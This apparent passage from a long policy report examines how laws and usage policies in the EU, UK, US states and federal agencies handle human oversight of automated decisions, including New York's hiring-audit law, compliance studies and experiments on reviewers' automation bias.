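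The two-person verification rule requires less than it seems to. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry can be enough to record each verification. The rule sets no minimum time for the check, and two colleagues who look at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

However, the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of this technology, so a government can remove the requirement where it matters most. A police force can't do so alone, because the exception has to come from the law, which makes it harder to obtain than a waiver an agency grants itself.

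Article 26 also requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to get authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They don't need it for an initial identification based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may never take a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on the output" of the system. In a country that had dropped the two-person rule, a single officer's agreement might satisfy this requirement, depending on what "solely" means.

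### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

European courts and regulators have argued about that word for years, because it also sets the scope of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

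Article 22 applies only when a decision is made without a human, so an organisation can try to avoid the rule by adding one. Suppose the invented bank has a loan officer confirm each of its 3,000 monthly refusals, spending twenty seconds on each. If the refusals then no longer count as solely automated, applicants lose their right under Article 22 to ask for a proper human review, and could be worse off than if the officer had never been involved.

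In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without really influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. On that view, a loan decision that the officer reviews for twenty seconds would probably still be solely automated.

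Courts have disagreed about how much human involvement is enough. Uber closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, which its software had helped to detect, and argued that employees had investigated before deciding. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court ruled for the drivers, finding that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The drivers had to sue to find out what Uber's reviewers did.

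The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA could otherwise disclaim the decision while the lender couldn't explain the score.

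After this ruling, the score can fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Whether it does depends on how strongly the officer's decision draws on the score, and the judges did not say how strongly it must. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers presumably draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 60% of them after reading their files might not.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

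The United Kingdom has written a version of the regulators' test into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's copy of Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

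The statute does not otherwise define "meaningful". Under the ICO's guidance, reviewers should have knowledge, experience, authority and independence, which gives the term some content. Ministers can also make regulations that settle whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful. This power is useful because it could replace a vague standard with a definite one that no deployer could lower, although a minister could also set that standard very low.

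The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. An organisation no longer needs one of the GDPR's three special grounds to do so, unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Privacy campaigners have reason to dislike this change, but it probably makes organisations less tempted to add a nominal reviewer. A British lender, for example, can now automate its refusals openly if it offers a proper review to anyone who asks.

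### California and Colorado

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules on automated decisions that two American states will start applying on 1 January 2027. The two states treat a human reviewer very differently. California's privacy regulations cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, it must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human.

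California's test is more precise than the British one and gives businesses a reason to appoint a proper reviewer. But the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewer qualifies, and if it decides that the reviewer does, nobody receives a notice that might prompt a complaint.

Colorado's new AI law applies when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance or public benefits, even if a human makes that decision. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it will start on 1 January unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

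Someone who receives an adverse decision may request "meaningful human review". According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's summary of the enacted version, the reviewer must be trained and have authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the system's output, and not "default" to it. This is among the better standards in any general AI law because it rules out Cigna's alleged practice of signing denials without opening the file.

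However, the deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general's first draft of the detailed rules (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026) lists seven factors for judging what is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the draft presumes in favour of review for some adverse outcomes, and the draft itself refers to the severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

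That August draft also includes rules to keep deployers from weakening a review. Where feasible, the reviewer must be independent, must not have made the original decision, and must not work under whoever did. Senior managers may not steer the reviewer, and AI may not assist with the review. A deployer that refuses someone can't give its "internal standards or policies" as the reason, because that would be too vague.

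The time needed for reviews depends on how many people request one. If one in twenty of the invented bank's 3,000 refused applicants did so, the bank would have 150 cases a month. At ten minutes each, they would take 25 hours, compared with 500 hours to review every refusal. A right to request review therefore takes much less staff time than a duty to review everything, but it protects only people who know about it and have the energy to use it.

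SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, banks and asset managers, still considers this too much. It asked for express permission to deny human review of high-volume decisions, such as job rejections and credit card refusals, where review would be commercially unreasonable. The deployer would instead have to state clearly which criteria led to the rejection. This would help an applicant spot a mistake, but the deployer could still decline to have anyone look at it.

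A revised draft of 6 October addresses nominal reviewers most directly. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, describes the draft. It presumes that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns a person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision matches it. The deployer can rebut this presumption, for instance with evidence, created at the time, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

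Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate system would trigger it, and a business might see less point in having a reviewer. The objection is fair if agreement is treated as proof, since a reviewer should agree with a good system most of the time. The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce the evidence, because only the deployer has records of what its reviewer read. Without that rule, an applicant would be in the same position as the Uber drivers.

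Enforcement will be lenient at first. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The office must adopt final rules before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, so the reviewer standards and the presumption could still change.

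### When US agencies use AI themselves

The American government has written similar rules for its own agencies. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the President. It concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

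Agencies must ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". This requirement is nearly circular and leaves each agency to work out what it means. They must also add a fail-safe where this is practicable and fits their existing practices. They must give people harmed by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Other duties are more definite. Agencies must test a system before using it, train its operators, and write an impact assessment that is reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.

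Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories are, including systems that assess eligibility for benefits, detect fraud, diagnose patients or forecast crime. An official can overcome the presumption by sending written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who passes them to OMB if asked. A system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so adding a caseworker doesn't automatically remove it from the category. But if a system flags benefit claims as possible fraud and a caseworker then investigates, the agency could argue that the investigation, not the flag, was the principal basis for stopping payments.

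The chief AI officer can also waive any of the minimum practices, including human oversight. To do so, the officer must determine in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which fits awkwardly with the power to waive the practices. The officer can't delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year, but does not need OMB's approval.

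Unlike the other deferring rules, including the military's weapons directive, M-25-21 requires an agency to publish a summary of every waiver and every decision that a listed use is not high-impact, with its justification, to the extent that law and government policy allow. An agency with no waivers or decisions of this kind must announce that. Journalists and members of Congress can therefore see where an agency has lowered its own requirements and ask why.

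Pilot projects are exempt from these requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its rules on high-impact uses. Other agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

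These laws and policies differ in whether a deployer can leave their scope by adding a reviewer:

| Rule | When it applies | Does a human reviewer take the deployer outside it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision is based solely on automated processing | Yes, if the reviewer has real influence and does not draw strongly on a score |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
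| California's regulations | A system makes a significant decision without human involvement | Yes, if the reviewer passes the three-part test |
| Colorado's law | A system's output materially influences the decision | Not automatically; under the October draft, the deployer may have to show that the reviewer worked independently |
| M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Not automatically, but the agency makes the first judgment |

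Rules like Colorado's seem better for the people affected, because they still apply when a deployer adds a reviewer who does very little. They also burden deployers whose reviewers are conscientious, though those deployers should find it fairly easy to produce the evidence.

### What the developers' usage policies require

A developer can restrict civilian customers through its usage policy even where the law does not. As first introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excluded general chatbots if their developers did not intend or market them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibited that use. This would have given developers a legal reason to write the prohibition, whether or not their customers obeyed it.

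The three largest American developers have each published a term on human review. These are the versions of September 2025 for Anthropic, October 2025 for OpenAI and December 2024 for Google:

| Developer | What the policy requires | Who reviews | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Review of advice and decisions that affect consumers in fields such as law, health, insurance, finance, employment and housing | A "qualified professional in that field" | Before the advice goes out or the decision becomes final |
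| OpenAI | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains "without human supervision" | Not specified | Not specified |

Each of these is formally an oversight floor, because someone other than the deployer sets it and the deployer can't lower it alone. Anthropic's is the most demanding. If a bank used Claude to decide on 10,000 consumer loans a month, a qualified person would have to review every decision, including approvals, before it became final. With an OpenAI model, the bank would also need human review, but a junior clerk could do it without breaching the wording. Google's "supervision" might require only that an employee watch the system and be able to intervene.

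None of the three policies sets a standard for the review itself, such as what the reviewer must read or how long the review should take. A twenty-second review by a qualified loan officer would arguably satisfy even Anthropic's term. In practice, the deployer sets the standard, though the developer can disagree and close the account.

Developers have little means of checking whether customers carry out human oversight. Their automated misuse detection covers only what a customer sends to the model and what comes back. It can't show whether a loan officer later opened the applicant's file, just as OpenAI can't tell from a military request whether an operator has approved a target. A developer could ask customers for review logs or send auditors, but the policies don't commit it to doing either, and it earns money from the customers it would be investigating.

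The people these terms are meant to protect generally can't enforce them. A refused borrower is not a party to the agreement between the bank and the developer, and may not know which model the bank used. The developer can also rewrite its policy. When Anthropic updated its terms in 2025, it clarified that the professional-review requirement applies to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. Large customers may negotiate different terms, as the Pentagon did. And a bank that finds every developer's policy too strict can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Many of these models' licences don't mention human review.

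## Why do rule-makers let deployers set the rule, and what happens when they do?

Rule-makers leave human oversight to deployers mainly because deployers know their own systems best, and because a single duty for every use would send reviewers to many cases that don't need them. Research on pollution suggests that letting firms set their own rules can work when a government makes them plan and someone measures the results. The closest test in AI is a New York City law on hiring software, which let employers judge whether it covered them. Few published the audits it calls for. Experiments show that people often miss a computer's mistakes, which is a problem for any oversight rule, whoever wrote it.

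### The case for leaving it to the deployer

Suppose that 150 of the invented bank's 3,000 monthly refusals are wrong. Spending ten minutes on each refusal would take 500 hours. By checking a sample, the bank might learn that 120 of the 150 mistakes fall among 600 applicants whose credit histories are too short for the model to judge well. Loan officers could spend 50 minutes on each of these 600 applicants in the same 500 hours. A legislature writing one rule for every lender could not know about this group, and another bank's model might fail on different people.

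Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. One in 20 of the bank's refusals is wrong, compared with one in five among the 600 applicants, so having the loan officers concentrate on that group should also help them stay alert.

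A bank may use the same language model to write meeting notes and refusal letters, and a review rule strict enough for the letters would be far too strict for the notes. Fixed rules also become outdated, as the 100-slide limit did when laboratories bought scanning machines. A deployer can change its own policy in an afternoon, which is useful when AI systems improve every few months.

These are good reasons to let the deployer propose a rule, but weaker reasons to let it make the final decision. A bank that knows where its model fails also knows what it would cost to fix the failures, and may prefer a rule that lets it avoid the expense.

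### Letting firms write rules under supervision

The lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a version of this idea, called enforced self-regulation, in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Each company drafts its own rules and submits them to a regulator. Public interest groups can comment, and the regulator can send the rules back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff then enforce the rules, and the compliance director must tell the regulator if management overrules the staff. Breaking an approved rule is against the law, even though the company wrote it.

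Under this scheme, the bank could still propose human approval for loans above $20,000, but it would need the regulator's agreement to raise the threshold to $100,000. Utah's contract with Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions, works in much the same way.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought rules written by companies themselves would fit better, be updated faster and be taken more seriously than rules from outside. They also saw that a company may draft rules that help it evade the purpose of the law, that its compliance staff are never wholly independent, and that the regulator has far more rules to read. The scheme needs a regulator that can escalate from persuasion to severe penalties when a company persistently refuses to cooperate.

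Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied the looser arrangement common in financial rules, in which firms must plan how to meet a public goal but choose the means. They drew on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and compared this approach with two more traditional ones:

| Kind of rule | What the regulator fixes | Where it should work best | A version for loan refusals |
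| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology-based | The method | Firms are much alike | A loan officer must read every refusal |
| Performance-based | The result | Results are easy to measure | No more than 1% of refusals may be wrong |
| Management-based | The planning | Firms differ, and results are hard to measure | The bank must study its model's errors and write a plan for reviewing them |

Human oversight of AI seems to fit the last row, because deployers differ widely and nobody has a ready count of wrong refusals. But a regulator that can't easily measure results will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators must intervene at several stages of a firm's work, partly because it is unclear what "good management" is. The later *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, describes the government as a "meta-regulator"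 that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge how well they do it.

A clause that only defers to the deployer's policy leaves out that second half. The academic case for letting firms write their own rules therefore supports something closer to FINRA's supervision of brokers than to the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI.

### What planning did for toxic chemicals

The most encouraging evidence comes from American factories. Fourteen states passed laws that made plants review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals, but generally did not require them to carry out these plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time in states with and without such laws. Plants that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to the others,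 and the effect lasted about six years.

Some of this improvement may come from how releases were reported. The plants reported their own releases, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. A plant whose use fell just below that threshold would seem to have cut its releases to zero. In a later paper on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline there. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also compared states that adopted pollution-prevention programmes at different times, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases. Even so, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that the gains are large or reliable enough to make this approach the main way of protecting the environment.

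The result is hard to extend to human oversight for two reasons. A factory that studies its use of chemicals often finds waste, so the plan can save it money, whereas a bank that studies its refusals may well conclude that it needs more loan officers. The factories also had to publish figures for their releases every year, so neighbours and journalists could see whether a plan had achieved anything, but banks publish no comparable figures for wrong refusals.

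### When having a policy counts as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination but did not say in detail what an employer had to do. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm. Judges then began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, sometimes without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates come to define what it means.

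Edelman and several colleagues tested the idea on a sample of about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. They reported in 2011 that judges had become more likely over time to defer to employers' internal structures. The Supreme Court gave these structures legal weight in 1998, when it allowed employers to defend against some sexual harassment claims by showing that they had a reasonable complaints procedure and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use it.

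The same could happen with "meaningful" or "appropriate" human oversight. If most lenders give their reviewers a dashboard and twenty seconds per refusal, a judge deciding what counts as meaningful review may look at what lenders normally do.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made a harsher argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats companies more leniently if they have programmes to prevent misconduct. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that many are window dressing. Courts can check a code of conduct or a training record much more easily than staff behaviour, so a company gets most of the legal benefit from the paperwork. Cigna's policies, for example, gave a doctor the final decision on medical claims, while its doctors allegedly signed denials in bulk.

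Some written plans do change what firms do, as they did at Bennear's factories, so this argument can be taken too far. But it is still hard for an outsider to tell a working oversight policy from a cosmetic one by reading it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a test of deployer discretion in AI. It concerns audits more than human review, but whether it applies depends on an employer's own account of how its staff use the software. The city enacted the law in 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) held hearings on two drafts of the detailed rules, adopted a final version in April 2023 (DCWP, 2023), and began enforcing the law that July.

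An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose whom to promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a different assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

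The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If software advances 300 of 500 men (60%) and 225 of 500 women (45%), the ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the software. However, a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law's rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it.

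The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by people or based on other evidence. An employer that ranks applicants only by an AI score is covered, but one that uses the same software and counts the score for 30% of the decision, with a recruiter's opinion of the CV and an interview counting for 35% each, is not. Applicants can't see these weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's view of them. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes this as a loophole that bills in the state legislature would close.

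### 391 employers and 18 audits

For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence of compliance in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so it leans towards professional jobs.

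| Employers checked | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the other 95% or so did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it every day but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover it. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have notified applicants by email, or may have published their audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

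The researchers then wrote to the employers, and 26 replied, 23 of them saying the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers gave them up too. This may be good for applicants if the tools were biased, but employers that give up the tools leave no more trace than employers that ignore the law.

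The published audits probably overrepresent tools that scored well. They contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This would be rational, because the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

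A year later, little had changed. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report suggests that nearly all of these companies use some kind of hiring software.

### The Comptroller's audit, and what followed

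In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had relied on complaints and had received two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report. The number may be low partly because some complaints never reached DCWP. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not get through to the agency. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

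DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. All 32 had already published an audit, so the check did not cover employers that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits under the law. DCWP agreed to track complaints properly and examine audits more closely. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all the potential violations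 the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows DCWP to investigate on its own initiative but that it rarely does. *Null Compliance* had described DCWP as lacking that power.

City politics has since changed. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's October strategy stressed enforcing existing city laws. A council bill from May would create an office in DCWP to receive complaints about AI, but the office could only recommend penalties. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish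 a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect the city's own employees and leaves Local Law 144 unchanged. It is unclear whether any of this has led to a penalty under the hiring law.

Weak enforcement explains some of New York's disappointing results, and a better complaints line would help. But applicants can't complain about being scored by software if they never learn that it happened, and an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. Federal agencies, by contrast, generally have to publish a summary when they decide that a listed use of AI is not high-impact. New York could have asked employers for a similar statement while still letting them decide initially whether they were exempt.

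### How often do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Human oversight can also fail when a deployer does everything the rule asks, according to Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The article surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some stress that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that nearly all of them assume people can spot an algorithm's errors, and that research mostly shows they can't. A human check may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

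Later experiments mostly support Green. In a 2025 study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which matters if the company also writes the policy on when to overrule the system.

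Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar the same year in a study of 528 people who screened CVs. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Under New York's rules, an employer whose recruiters worked like this might claim to be exempt by saying that the recruiters' judgment outweighed the AI's score.

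Training does not necessarily solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The trial was small, but the gap was too large to put down to chance.

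The design of the review task can make human oversight worse. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 participants, people who had to correct any AI error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag errors, presumably because finding a mistake meant extra work. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. A loan officer who must write a memo to reverse a refusal, but can confirm one with a click, is in the same position.

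In early 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. In the first, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. In a later experiment, payment and immediate feedback helped people but did not remove the effect.

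Most of these participants had nothing at stake, and a professional who will be held responsible for a mistake may be more careful. But the experimenters planted errors far more often than a good system makes them, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, is more encouraging. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI software estimated the risk of cancer, and only the highest-risk mammograms went to two readers, while the rest went to one. The readers could also see what the software had marked. Among the nearly 106,000 women in the trial, screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and took 44% fewer readings. Results published in January 2026 showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with the AI and 1.76 without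 it. Targeted human attention can work well, but the researchers had fixed the rule for a second reading in advance, and they followed the women for two years to find out which cancers the screening had missed.

### What reviewers' mistakes mean for both kinds of rule

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in 2023 that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. Whether a human check is worthwhile therefore depends on how many mistakes reviewers fix and how many they add.

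For the invented bank, 150 refusals a month are wrong and 2,850 are right. If loan officers review them all, catch half of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 2% of the right ones, they fix 75 mistakes and add 57. The bank has 18 fewer mistakes for 500 hours of work. If they catch only a fifth, they fix 30 and still add 57, so the review leaves the bank's decisions slightly worse. (A wrongly refused borrower and a loan that goes bad are different harms, so a simple count is only a rough guide.)

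Under a clause that defers to the bank, the bank chooses which decisions to review. If it reviews only the 600 applicants with short credit histories, and its loan officers are as good as in the first case, they fix 60 mistakes and add about 10, which is a much better result than reviewing everyone. If it instead reviews only loans above $100,000, its loan officers see about 18 refusals a month, of which perhaps one is wrong. The clause allows either policy, and the second costs the bank much less.

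A duty to review every refusal would stop the bank from choosing the cheap policy. It would also stop the bank from choosing the best one, unless the rule let it show that a narrower review corrects more mistakes. The duty would not guarantee even the 18 corrections, since loan officers could click through the refusals as Citigroup's trader clicked through the warnings.

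## What would an independent minimum of human oversight look like?

An independent minimum of human oversight, or oversight floor, would specify which decisions need a person and what that person must read and be able to do. Only an outside body could grant lasting exemptions or change the rule, and it would also check the records. No general AI rule does all of this, although in cervical screening the limit on how many slides one person may read comes close. Most of the parts already appear in American insurance laws, a White House memorandum and proposals for military procurement.

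### A trigger that depends on the outcome

The trigger for human oversight should depend on what happens to someone, such as a refused loan, a denied treatment or an attack, and not on how far the deployer says it relied on AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 Bank of England survey of British financial firms as finding that 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. A trigger that applied only when no human took part would miss nearly all of these applications.

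Under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, American federal agencies must apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. Whether a system is high-impact depends partly on its effect on people's rights or safety, and partly on whether its output is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some agencies reclassified systems instead of applying the practices by the April 2026 deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that its AI records system was not high-impact after all, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot assistants.

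Those decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant does not usually decide anyone's benefits. But each agency decided about its own systems, and the minimum practices then stopped applying to them. An outcome is harder to reclassify, because a bank's records show whether it refused a loan, and nobody has to work out how much the software contributed.

The invented bank could still avoid review by recording a refusal as an offer of a smaller loan, so the definition of the trigger should cover any offer below what the applicant asked for. If the bank makes 500 such offers a month on top of its 3,000 refusals, its loan officers have 3,500 cases to review.

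Deployers often have a person review only the cases in which the software reports low confidence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of one model on one labelling task, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. If the model is wrong but confident, reviewers would not see the error. Deployers should therefore be allowed to use confidence scores to add cases to the review queue, but not to remove cases that the trigger covers.

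### What the reviewer must see and do

New York State Legislature's *A. 11048*, a bill on health insurers that is not law, contains the most detailed standard in any recent proposal. Before denying care, a clinician would have to open the patient's individual records, document the review, and sign a statement giving the time spent and whether they had read the actual records or a prepared summary. Reading the actual records will matter more as AI writes more of the summaries, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can't find a fact it left out.

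Laws passed in 2026 require less. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a competent clinician to review and approve any denial on medical grounds that would otherwise rest on AI output alone. The insurer must describe its oversight process to the state, including the reviewer's qualifications. But the law does not specify what the clinician must read, so a clinician who approved a denial based on a one-line recommendation might comply.

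The reviewer should also have to act on the individual case. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that the British regulator does not count designing a system as meaningful involvement, because the designer's work ends before any real decision arises. British military policy is looser, since it accepts control through settings chosen beforehand.

One objection is that reviewers will rubber-stamp whatever they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that approving every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", and lists remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation, and can give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option.

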